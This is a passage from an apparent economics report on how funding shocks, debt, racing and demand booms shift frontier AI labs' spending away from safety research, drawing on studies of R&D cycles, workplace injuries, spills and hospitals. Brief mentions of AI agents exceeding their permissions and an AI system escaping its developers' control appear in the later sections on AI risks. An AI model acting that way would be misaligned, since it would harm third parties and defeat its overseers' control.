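A lab can't easily cut spending that is fixed by contract. If 60 of its 100 units of spending are fixed, a 20% fall in its budget halves the rest. Safety work then suffers if most of the fixed spending is on capabilities research. Suppose the lab has committed 50 units to a large training run that it can't stop without losing the work. Of the 30 units left in the reduced budget, about 26 go to products and 4 to safety. Safety then gets roughly a twelfth as much as capabilities research, down from a sixth.

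Long contracts could also protect safety work. In the filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can move chips between uses. It must pay for most of that pool whatever happens, so a funding shock wouldn't take away the chips at once. The early cuts would probably fall on hiring, pay and new contracts. Anthropic also warns that if its needs change, its leased infrastructure may suit them poorly. Chips set up for training might then stay in capabilities research because they would be hard to use for customers.

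Debt can also change what owners want. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave the classic account of how owners who have borrowed money can gain by taking risks at their lenders' expense. Suppose a lab owes $100 billion next year. A cautious plan would leave it worth $90 billion, all of which would go to the lenders. An enormous training run has a 20% chance of making it worth $200 billion and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $20 billion. On average, the training run leaves the lab worth $56 billion, $34 billion less than the cautious plan. But the owners' average payoff rises from nothing to $20 billion, while the lenders' falls from $90 billion to $36 billion.

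If a lab's debts had left its shares nearly worthless, its owners would favour long shots over steady product work. They would also have little reason to pay for safety research, because a disaster couldn't cost them much more than they had already lost. Lenders know this and can charge higher interest from the start or limit new projects in the loan terms, so owners bear much of the cost of their incentive to gamble. Frontier labs have also raised far more by selling shares than by borrowing. Their compute commitments work somewhat like debt, so the theory could come to matter to them, but only in a crisis much deeper than any a leading lab faced in 2026.

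### Rivals in a race

The analysis so far has assumed a lab with no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, s, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

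If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of n teams weighs a better chance of winning against a riskier victory. The two balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at 1, if the formula gives more. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a precaution level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

Financial trouble could raise or lower precautions. If some labs ran out of money, the fewer remaining teams would take more care. But if nervous investors funded only the leader, coming second would be much worse, which is like a rise in enmity (e). With μ at 1, removing one of five teams while raising e from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower precautions from 0.40 to 0.31.

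What teams know about each other matters a good deal. With two teams and maximum enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both teams know both. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closer to the opposite view, finding that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to agree to slow down. Their firms choose a speed at every moment and can react to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot cooperate. Labs that deal with each other for years seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that model, firms can go on racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high.

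Real labs talk as if they were in a race. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A lab with a small lead may be unwilling to accept even a short delay. In Gan's example, halving the share of compute that goes to capabilities research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by about four months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, separates the contest from two other reasons to go fast: impatience and the fact that others would bear much of the harm. Money could affect all three, because a lab that needs cash now is also more impatient.

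There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

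Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han found it by exploring the data afterwards, and in the full regressions it was statistically significant only when they accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise). The players were also volunteers playing for small sums, so a company's board may not behave the same way.

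### Safety that customers or regulators demand

Suppose that 6 of the lab's 10 units of safety compute go to product-facing work, which helps to bring in money, and 4 go to long-term safety research. When cash is short, λ raises the weight on product-facing safety work as well as on products. With λ at 1 and a budget of 80, product-facing safety work rises from 6 units to 7, and long-term research falls from 4 to 2.4. Total safety compute drops only from 10 to 9.4, so anyone looking only at the total would miss a cut of about 40% in long-term research.

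Drawing on the study of insurance, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect forward-looking research on unlikely but very large catastrophes. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the conflict between safety and performance can almost disappear when customers will buy only a safe product, as with self-driving cars. Long-term safety research could get similar protection if it also made models better. Gan's cases include such spillovers, which make safety work cheaper for a lab to fund.

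A legal minimum would protect safety more directly. If regulators required the lab to keep 10 units for safety during the squeeze, the lab would split the other 70 evenly between products and capabilities. No such minimum exists yet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and independent audits, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research. Regulators would also have to define safety work, or labs would meet the minimum with work they already needed to do for customers.

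### What would confirm or refute these predictions

A falling safety share doesn't by itself show that investors caused the fall, since a cash squeeze and a sales boom can produce the same split. An outsider would also need to know the lab's cost of raising money, its total compute and whether it was turning customers away. Anthropic told investors that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so even the company may not have all of these records. Mining and other industries that must report injuries are easier to study.

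| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash squeeze | After funding gets dearer, safety and capabilities lose similar proportions of their compute and products gain | The split stays the same, or products lose, while demand is steady |
| Sales boom | Safety's share falls when chips are short and recovers when new data centres open | Safety's share doesn't change during the shortage, or never recovers |
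| Unmeasured work | Long-term research shrinks before safety work with countable results, and less so in labs that give it a fixed budget | Both kinds of safety work shrink together |
| Fixed bills | Labs with more inflexible commitments cut the rest of their work harder | Cuts don't vary with commitments |
| Owners near bankruptcy | Labs close to default start larger and riskier training runs | They shrink their training runs and sell assets |
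| Racing | Labs shorten safety testing after a rival overtakes them or shortens its own | Testing time doesn't depend on what rivals do |
| Required safety | Safeguards that customers or laws demand hold steady while long-term research falls | Both fall at the same rate |

OpenAI and Anthropic offered an unusually good comparison in late 2026, because OpenAI was struggling to finish a funding round while Anthropic had just gone public. If funding drives these choices, OpenAI's long-term safety research should have shrunk relative to Anthropic's over the same months. But the two companies' sales were also diverging, which could explain a difference, and a comparison would need regular figures from both.

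## What happens to research when money runs short in other industries?

Business spending on research and development (R&D) tends to fall in recessions, although according to the opportunity-cost theory research should be countercyclical, meaning that firms do more of it in a recession. Engineers who are developing future products can't also work on current orders, so research reduces a firm's current sales. That loss is smaller when customers are buying less.

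Firms may do less research in a slump because they lack the money, or because they prefer to have new products ready for a boom. The economist Gadi Barlevy argued for the second explanation in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007). Rivals soon copy a new product, so a firm wants to sell it while demand is high, even if the research would have been cheaper during the slump. Barlevy found no sign that firms' current cash flow affects how their research responds to the business cycle. In *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (2008), Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues replied that cash flow from earlier periods does have an effect in Barlevy's own estimates. They favour the first explanation and tested it on French firms.

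### Missed payments in France

Their model has a firm that divides its money between equipment, which pays back at once, and research, which pays back later. A firm that can borrow freely chooses

research ÷ equipment = (d ÷ c) × [p + (1 − p) × sales in the other state ÷ sales now]

Here d and c set how fast the costs of equipment and research rise, p is the chance that current conditions last, and "the other state" is a boom if the firm is in a slump, and the reverse. The ratio rises when sales are low. A firm that has reached its borrowing limit instead chooses

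research ÷ equipment = μ × sales now

where μ measures how much it can borrow against its current earnings. This ratio falls when sales are low.

For example, suppose sales are 20% above normal in good years and 20% below in bad ones, with a 75% chance that conditions last. If the two kinds of investment have the same costs and the firm can't spend more on research than it currently earns, the model gives the following amounts, in arbitrary units.

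| Situation | Equipment | Research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 60 | 55 | 48% |
| Bad year, easy credit | 40 | 45 | 53% |
| Bad year, tight credit | 46 | 37 | 44% |

Even when credit is easy, a firm spends less on research in a bad year because it expects poor sales to continue for a while, though research's share of its investment rises. When credit is tight, the firm buys more equipment than it otherwise would because equipment brings in cash quickly.

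The data came from the French central bank, the Banque de France, and covered 12,966 firms that had invested in research at least once between 1993 and 2004. The median firm had 32 employees. Aghion and colleagues couldn't observe credit constraints directly, so they looked for firms that had failed to pay a supplier in the previous year. French banks must report such failures within four business days, and the central bank passes the reports on to other banks. After a missed payment, firms got fewer and smaller new loans. About 7% of firms missed a payment in a typical year and a third did so at least once, so a missed payment didn't usually mean a firm was close to bankruptcy.

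Among firms without a recent missed payment, a 10% fall in sales raised research's share of investment by about 0.2 percentage points in the same year, a noticeable change given that the average share was only 5%. Among firms with a recent missed payment, the share fell by about 0.25 points according to Aghion and colleagues, although their table of estimates implies about 0.4. These firms didn't make up for the fall when sales recovered, so they did less research on average over the whole cycle. The pattern was clearest in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, or that own few buildings and machines a lender could seize.

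The published version of *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012), which covers 1994 to 2004, concludes that research is countercyclical in firms without credit constraints and becomes procyclical as constraints tighten. The evidence is much stronger for the constrained firms. In the working paper, unconstrained firms' research spending fell when sales fell, though only about a tenth as strongly as their equipment spending, so the countercyclical result there is for research's share of investment.

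Another test in the working paper weakens even that result. A firm's investment can affect its sales, so Aghion and colleagues used exchange rates and growth in foreign markets to isolate changes in sales that French exporters didn't cause. The link between sales and the research share then disappeared for unconstrained firms but remained for constrained ones. The estimate for constrained firms is hard to believe, though, because it implies that a 10% fall in sales would cut the research share by roughly five to seven points, at least as much as the average firm's whole share.

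The study also counts only the research that firms record as an investment in their accounts. This leaves out much of researchers' pay, which is steadier, so total research budgets probably varied less than these figures suggest.

### Share sales and the 1990s boom

Frontier labs raise most of their money by selling shares, and so did young American technology companies in the 1990s. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen's *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009) estimated how research at US high-tech firms responded to the firms' own cash flow and to new share sales. Each had a significant effect at young firms but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the decade's R&D boom.

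Brown and Petersen (2007) found the same pattern during the crash in a companion draft, *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*. They studied six American industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components, and counted every company listed since 1970 as a newcomer. Nearly all the newcomers had joined the Nasdaq, where share prices soared in the late 1990s and then collapsed. The newcomers' research rose and fell with the money they raised by selling shares, while research at established companies hardly changed. This mattered for the whole economy because by 2000 newcomers did more than half of the research in five of the six industries.

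Investors may have bought shares in the same years that researchers had their best ideas, in which case money would explain less of the increase in research. Comparing newcomers with established companies partly guards against this mistake, since better opportunities should have raised research at established companies too. But the comparison can't rule out that the internet offered more to newcomers than to companies with older products to defend.

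### Which budgets do firms protect?

Young companies would have cut research more in the crash if they hadn't saved cash beforehand. *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) estimates that young firms' reserves reduced the swings in their research spending by about 75% between 1998 and 2002. On that estimate, a research budget that moved by $20 million would have moved by $80 million without the cash. Brown and Petersen argue that this stability is worth paying for because research is expensive to stop and restart. Firms that could raise money easily appear to have kept their research steady without using reserves.

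In *Which Investments Do Firms Protect?*, Brown and Petersen followed firms through the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that did research typically cut spending on buildings and equipment far more than they cut R&D. They spent their cash reserves on research, and some appear to have let their buildings and equipment run down. This pattern was strongest among the firms most likely to have trouble raising money.

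Gao and Zhao (2017), in *R&D Dynamics and Corporate Cash*, doubt that innovative firms hold so much cash mainly because of the cost of stopping and restarting research. In their model, which also included the other usual explanations, this cost had a relatively small effect on cash holdings. Trouble raising money, competition, and the risk that one firm's discoveries will help others mattered more. A firm might still use cash it had saved for other reasons to fund research in a crisis.

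These American results seem to contradict the French ones, where research spending fell relative to equipment spending in firms short of money. Cash reserves probably explain part of the difference, because a French firm that couldn't pay a supplier was unlikely to have a large one. The French measure also leaves out much of researchers' pay, which firms have good reason to protect if they don't want to lose trained staff.

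### The 2008 crisis in a survey and in Spain

*The Real Effects of Financial Constraints* (Campello, Graham and Harvey, 2009) surveyed 1,050 chief financial officers in 39 countries in late 2008 about their firms' plans. It classed a firm as constrained if its finance chief said that difficulty getting credit had affected its operations a great deal. The 115 constrained firms in the United States planned, on average, to cut technology spending by 22%, marketing by 33%, employment by 11% and capital spending by 9% over the following year. Other American firms planned to cut employment by 2.7% and leave capital spending almost unchanged.

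To check whether constrained firms were simply weaker companies, Campello and colleagues compared each one with unconstrained firms of a similar size, ownership, credit rating and industry. The constrained firms' planned cuts in technology spending were still 11 percentage points deeper, about twice the gap before the crisis. They had also used about a fifth of their cash and other liquid assets during 2008, and 86% of them said they had passed up attractive projects for lack of outside finance, compared with 44% of the other firms.

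The survey recorded plans and opinions at a frightening moment, and only 5% to 8% of the invited American executives replied. Campello and colleagues acknowledge that some of the firms making the deepest cuts may have been investing too much before the crisis. "Technology spending" could also include a good deal of ordinary computer equipment as well as research.

In Spain, the crisis coincided with a severe shortage of bank credit. Garicano and Steinwender (2016), in *Survive Another Day*, used a yearly survey of about 1,800 manufacturers from 2003 to 2010. They reasoned that a firm that might run out of cash will prefer spending that pays back before then. A recession reduces nearly all spending. To separate the effect of scarce credit from that of the recession, they compared different kinds of investment within the same firm in the same year.

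Garicano and Steinwender ranked investments by how long they last, using the share of value each loses in a year: 60% for advertising, about 30% for computers and software, 20% for research, 12% for machinery and 10% for furniture and office equipment. After 2008, firms cut the longest-lived investment by 17 percentage points more than the shortest-lived. Garicano and Steinwender calculate that an 11% tax on the longest-lived investment would have had the same effect.

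Research is in the middle of this ranking. If it loses 20% of its value in a year, its lifetime is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 years, against 1.67 for advertising. Each extra year of lifetime deepened the cut by about 2 points, so the estimate implies that research fell roughly 7 points more than advertising and 7 points less than machinery.

The averages for each category differ from the estimated pattern. After the crisis, spending on computers and software fell by 38% and advertising by 21%, while research fell by only 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates are better evidence about the effect of credit because, unlike the averages, they control for differences between firms and years. But research spending held up in practice, and the large fall in computer spending suggests that finance chiefs who planned to cut "technology" may have been thinking mostly of equipment.

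The strongest evidence that credit was responsible is that Spanish-owned firms shifted away from long-lived investment, while foreign-owned firms, which could often borrow through a parent company abroad, did not. Firms that had relied heavily on short-term debt in 2007, and so had to renew more of it in the crisis, also shifted further.

### Venture capital in hot and cold markets

Venture capital magnifies these cycles because investors choose which companies get started as well as how much money each receives. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) compared American start-ups that received their first venture money when venture investment was high with those first funded when it was low. Companies funded in the high periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher valuations on their first day of trading, held more patents,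 and received more citations to those patents.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors experiment more when money is plentiful, since foolish investing alone would lead to more failures but no better successes. A young company usually needs several rounds of funding before it can support itself, so an early investor is also betting that others will have money to invest in a year or two. If they might not, a safe project that can soon support itself looks better than an unusual one that can't. A downturn in venture funding can therefore remove the most original projects first, including some that would have succeeded.

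Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) found in *Financial Distancing* that the patents venture-backed start-ups applied for in recessions between 1976 and 2017 were less original, received fewer citations and drew less on fundamental science than those from other periods. Early-stage investment is especially sensitive to the economy. It fell by 38% in the first two months after Covid-19 reached the United States, while investment in more established start-ups barely changed. Patents are an imperfect guide to AI research, much of which labs keep secret or publish without patenting.

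### How far do these results apply to frontier labs?

Of the firms in these studies, OpenAI and Anthropic most resemble the young American technology companies that pay for research by selling shares. Both labs are much bigger, but in 2026 neither could pay for its plans out of its own profits. DeepMind is more like the foreign-owned firms in Spain, because its parent, Alphabet, can raise money for it, though Alphabet now needs outside money itself.

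Labs hold far more cash than the companies Brown and Petersen studied. The leading newcomers of the 1980s and 1990s raised, on average, about $20 million in venture capital and more than $1 billion from public shareholders, in 2000 dollars. OpenAI's $130 billion would cover a little over two years of its forecast cash burn after 2026 if it raised nothing more. The fall in the Nasdaq that began in March 2000 lasted about two and a half years. In a slump of that length, OpenAI would use up its reserve, and sooner if sales fell below forecast.

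In 2008, firms protected research partly by delaying purchases of machines and buildings. A lab that rents its compute under long contracts has fewer purchases to delay. It could stop renewing its short-term contracts, but these supply extra chips that it needs only when demand is high.

The same contracts make the opportunity-cost theory fit labs unusually well. A lab that lost customers but had enough money to survive could use the chips it had already paid for to do research at almost no extra cost. If investors left and customers stayed, running experiments on those chips would mean giving up sales just when the lab most needed cash.

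Brown and Petersen's reason for keeping research steady also applies better to people than to chips. A lab that dismisses a research team may lose it to a rival for good, but it can pause most experiments and run them again a month later. Experiments use most research compute, so research could fluctuate more at a frontier lab than at a drug company with the same amount of cash, even if the number of researchers hardly changed.

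Barlevy's explanation would also apply to labs that never ran short of money. Rivals can match a new model within months, so a lab has reason to release its best work while customers are spending freely. If that motive is strong, a large cash reserve would do less to maintain research in a slump than the American studies suggest.

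## What happens to safety when money runs short, or when business booms?

Few companies record what they spend on safety, so economists can't follow safety budgets through a downturn the way they follow research budgets. Instead, they count harms such as injuries, chemical spills and hospital readmissions. A firm short of cash may put off repairs and training. A firm with more orders than it can fill may also put them off, because workers in training aren't producing anything. That lost output is the opportunity cost of safety, and it is highest when business is booming. In the 100-unit model of a lab, safety lost compute in both situations. Data from factories, mines and hospitals show how far real firms behave the same way.

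### Injuries at firms short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) matched official injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. The workplaces averaged about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

They first compared each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for changes that affected its whole industry or state. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Future debt did not predict injuries, so the injuries probably didn't cause the debt. But a firm's cash flow and cash balance had no clear effect in the same comparison, and bad management might have caused both the debt and the injuries.

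Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave firms with such profits more cash. When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, firms with a lot of debt due in 2008 struggled to refinance it. And when oil prices rose, companies that owned oil businesses had more cash to spend at their other workplaces. In each case Cohn and Wardlaw paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared injury rates.

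| Event | Change in injury rate | Change if cash flow had moved by one standard deviation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | about 2% lower | 8.7% lower | Less certain when both workplaces in a pair must come from the same industry |
| Debt due in the crisis, 2008 | about 3% higher | 11.9% higher | The two groups came from different industries, and their injury rates were already moving differently |
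| Oil price rises, 2002 to 2009 | about 2% lower for each doubling of the price | 8.4% lower | Only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 firms |

Cohn and Wardlaw stress the larger figures. The measured changes are smaller because, by their own rough estimate, the tax holiday and the crisis each moved the average affected firm's cash by less than a third of a standard deviation. The best argument for the result is that the three events were largely unrelated, so any explanation other than money would have to fit all of them.

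Injuries also seem to cost a firm's owners money. A firm's market value was 6.1% lower after its injury rate rose by one standard deviation, which Cohn and Wardlaw translate into about $99,000 per injury. Bad management could explain part of that link too. But if the estimate is roughly right, firms short of cash skimp on safety spending that would have paid for itself. This spending is easy to put off because replacing a steel hoisting cable with a synthetic one costs money now and prevents an injury only when a cable snaps, perhaps years later.

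Losing cash may affect safety more than gaining it. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018), a draft paper, examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in American states' corporate taxes. Injuries rose by 6% in the year after an increase, and by 9.4% compared with workplaces just across the state border, while cuts had no similar effect. The result for cuts is hard to reconcile with the 2004 tax holiday, when a windfall seems to have reduced injuries. The rise in injuries is also surprisingly large for tax increases that averaged 0.8 of a percentage point, so the exact figures deserve some doubt.

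### Injuries when metal prices rise

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines from 1983 to 2015. In their theory, accidents depend on how much a mine produces, how much time it gives to safety training, and how good its equipment is. A higher metal price leads the mine to produce more and train less, but it also makes equipment easier to finance:

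change in accidents = rise from extra output + rise from lost training − fall from better equipment

The theory doesn't predict whether the total is positive or negative, but it does predict that extra cash without a price rise will reduce accidents, because only the equipment term changes.

Metal prices make a good test because no single American mine can move world markets. When the price of its metal rose by 10%, a mine employed about 2% more people and had about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Routine government inspections found about 1.3% more breaches of safety rules, including more that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the operator. Injuries rose most among newly hired miners, but they also rose among experienced miners. Falls and injuries from machinery both increased, so longer hours and fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

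To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues used the fact that many mines belong to groups that also mine other metals. If the price of silver rises, a group that mines both gold and silver has more money, but its gold is worth no more than before. A 10% rise in the prices of the metals its sister mines produced cut a mine's injury rate by about 0.2%. Prices of metals the group didn't mine had no effect, as expected if cash was responsible.

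The mining results are therefore compatible with Cohn and Wardlaw's. Cohn and Wardlaw studied events that changed how much cash firms had but not the value of an extra unit of output, so their results show the effect of cash alone. A rise in metal prices brings in cash but also makes each hour of lost production more expensive, and in mining the second effect is larger. The two mining estimates don't show how much larger, because Charles and colleagues couldn't see how much of the extra cash a parent company passed on.

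Mines in a larger group also reacted about twice as strongly to a rise in the price of their own metal as stand-alone mines did, although the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). A mine that can already get money from its parent gains little safety from the extra cash, so the higher price mostly adds pressure to produce. Anthropic was in a similar position after its IPO.

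Booms may be more dangerous in mining than at AI labs, because high prices encourage mining companies to dig in deeper or less stable ground, where each extra tonne is more dangerous to extract than the last. A lab that serves more of the same customers doesn't face that problem, but one that rushes its agents into unfamiliar kinds of work might.

### Pressure from analysts and lenders

Managers may also neglect safety when their firm has enough cash but is about to disappoint investors. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used government injury data to compare firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. From 2002 to 2011,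 about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider. After adjusting for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

The firms that landed just above a forecast also had heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending. Managers who are short of a target can push staff harder or cancel training, both of which raise that quarter's profit. The weakness of this evidence is that firms don't land just above a forecast at random, and a company that does so by overworking its staff may have other bad practices.

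Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, and managers of those firms were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The two findings don't conflict, because a firm could be safer when many people watch it and still cut corners in a quarter when it is about to miss its forecast.

Lenders can apply pressure more directly through loan covenants, which are promises such as keeping the firm's net worth above a set level. If a firm breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment, and lenders use that threat to influence how the firm is run. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) follows 2,049 American firms from 2000 to 2017. It mainly compares firms just below a covenant limit with firms just above it, which should otherwise be much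 alike.

Firms had 22% more health and safety violations in the year after breaking a covenant. The average firm had 0.31 violations a year, so that is about one extra violation for every 14 firms. Chatterjee and colleagues also report an 83% rise in penalties, but their estimate (0.144 on a logarithmic scale) would ordinarily mean about 15%, and most firms paid no penalty. The increase in violations is easier to believe. Violation counts depend partly on where inspectors look, but injury rates at high-hazard workplaces, which come from separate data, also rose.

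Heavily indebted firms and firms without a credit rating accounted for most of the effect. It was smaller, and not clearly different from zero, at heavily unionized firms. Most AI researchers have no union, but the threat of leaving for a rival lab may give them some of the same bargaining power.

### Harm to patients and neighbours

Patients and neighbours are worse placed than workers, who can see many of the hazards they face and whose employers pay some of the cost of injuring them. In *Merchants of Death*, Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2024) studied hospitals after their banks took a stress test, in which the Federal Reserve assesses whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Tested banks tend to become more cautious about risky borrowers, which hospitals often are. Between 2010 and 2016, the affected hospitals got smaller, shorter and more expensive loans than hospitals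 whose banks had not been tested.

The hospitals responded by filling more beds. The average affected hospital took in 367 more patients a year, and patient revenue rose by 5.7%. But each doctor had more patients, and staff more often missed recommended steps, such as reopening a heart attack patient's blocked artery within 90 minutes. Aghamolla and colleagues estimate that the affected hospitals together readmitted 1,495 more patients a year and that 859 more pneumonia patients died. These totals depend on adjusting correctly for how ill the patients were, because the hospitals were changing whom they admitted.

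From its accounts alone, a hospital would have appeared to be coping well with expensive credit. The same could happen at a lab that responded to a funding shock by signing up many more users without adding to the few people who watch for misuse.

*Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) matched American spill reports from 1990 to 2012 with the accounts of the firms responsible. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow was associated with about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next. Spills caused by staff mistakes were more closely related to the current year's cash flow, and equipment failures to the previous year's, which makes sense if neglected machines take time to break. Fast-growing firms had more spills, as the opportunity-cost explanation predicts.

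Cohn and Deryugina also used the tax holiday and the 2008 debt squeeze, and found larger but less precise effects. Few firms were affected and spills are rare, so the tax-holiday result weakens when firms are compared only with others in their industry. Firms with a lot of debt due in 2008 had no general rise in spills that year, but had more in 2009 and 2010. A lab that cut maintenance of its security systems might similarly look safe until well after the financial trouble had passed.

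Spills are accidents, but a firm also chooses how much pollution to release in its normal operations. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied American firms' toxic releases from 1990 to 2014. Releases fell by 8% to 18% when a firm's finances eased because of the 2004 tax holiday, a rise in the value of its property (which makes borrowing easier) or a surge of mutual fund money into its shares. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found a similar fall when American monetary policy made it easier for some parent companies to raise money.

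The social cost estimate in Xu and Kim's summary for investors is less reliable. It puts the damage at $428 million for an average firm in one year but only about $8 billion for all firms over the whole period, and those figures can't both be right. The evidence on enforcement is more useful. Plants in areas where air pollution exceeds legal limits, which regulators watch closely and penalize heavily, released 30% less on average. Firms shifted clean-up spending to those areas from places with looser rules. Small polluters, which regulators check less, reacted to financial trouble much more than large ones.

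### Which AI risks are like which harms?

Cohn and Deryugina's theory shows why it matters who bears the harm. A firm keeps spending on prevention until

fall in the chance of a spill per extra dollar × cost of the spill to the firm = 1 + cost of raising an extra dollar

Suppose $1 million of maintenance cuts the chance of a spill by five percentage points, and a spill would cost the firm $30 million and its neighbours another $70 million. The maintenance saves the firm $1.5 million on average and saves everyone together $5 million. A firm that can raise money easily will pay for it. A firm that pays an extra 60 cents for every dollar it raises will not, because the work would cost it $1.6 million, more than the $1.5 million it would save. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would do the maintenance in either case.

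| Harm in the studies | Who bears most of it | What makes the firm care | Similar AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injury | Workers, and the firm itself | Higher wages and insurance, lost working time | An AI agent damages the lab's own systems |
| Poor hospital care | Customers who can't easily judge quality | Penalties, complaints | A model gives a customer bad medical advice or leaks the customer's data |
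| Chemical spill | Neighbours | Clean-up costs and fines | A criminal uses a model to attack someone who has no dealings with the lab |
| Routine toxic release | Neighbours, over many years | Inspectors, where they are active | A model makes fraud cheaper, and nobody traces the losses back to it |

If labs behave like these firms, financial trouble will weaken protection against all four kinds of AI risk, but labs have some reason of their own to guard against the first two. Workers and customers can also leave, while communities near a plant usually can't. Neither self-interest nor the threat of people leaving pushes a lab to prevent attacks on third parties or untraced fraud, so its spending on preventing them depends more on liability and regulators. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could do far more damage than any lab could pay for, and none of the studies covers a harm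 of that size.

The 14% average fall in toxic releases after financial trouble eased and the 9% fall in injuries for a given amount of cash measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether outsiders suffer more than workers when money is tight. Xu and Kim's evidence that polluters respond to inspection is a better guide. It supports the 100-unit model's prediction that safety work that customers or regulators demand would survive a cash squeeze better than long-term research.

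### Counting injuries and counting catastrophes

Economists can detect changes of a few per cent in workplace injuries only because injuries are so common. American workers suffer more than 3.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses a year. If incidents happen independently, comparing two equal groups of firms takes roughly 840 incidents in each group to tell a 10% increase from chance. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

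Even the spill data include few of the most severe accidents. Cohn and Deryugina found some sign that spills causing injuries or evacuations became rarer after good years for cash flow, but not that fatal ones did. Firms averaged about one fatal spill in 1,400 years of operation, so a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Labs could count smaller failures, such as agents that exceed their permissions, and outsiders could check whether these rise when money is short. But we don't know whether a lab with few small failures is also less likely to have a disastrous one.

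Factories can also buy machine guards and training that reliably prevent injuries, while a lab may fund alignment research for years without finding a method that works on stronger models. A 10% cut to that research could therefore matter very little or a great deal, and injury studies can't narrow that range.

The largest difference between mines and frontier labs is that labs also spend extra cash on larger training runs. In the mining theory, cash alone doesn't change how much a mine digs.

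## What do drug and chip makers show about slow, expensive research?

Drug and chip makers must pay for years of uncertain research before they have a product to sell, and both industries have been through severe slumps. We can learn little about such companies from accidents at mines and factories, which already have something to sell. Drug makers must also convince a regulator that a product is safe and effective before they sell it. If that legal requirement keeps their safety testing going during a slump, AI labs under a similar rule might behave the same way.

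### Why drug companies drop projects and keep the tests

In the United States, a developer first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for testing the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. These trials usually run through three phases before the company can apply to sell the drug. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

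| Phase | People in the trial | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

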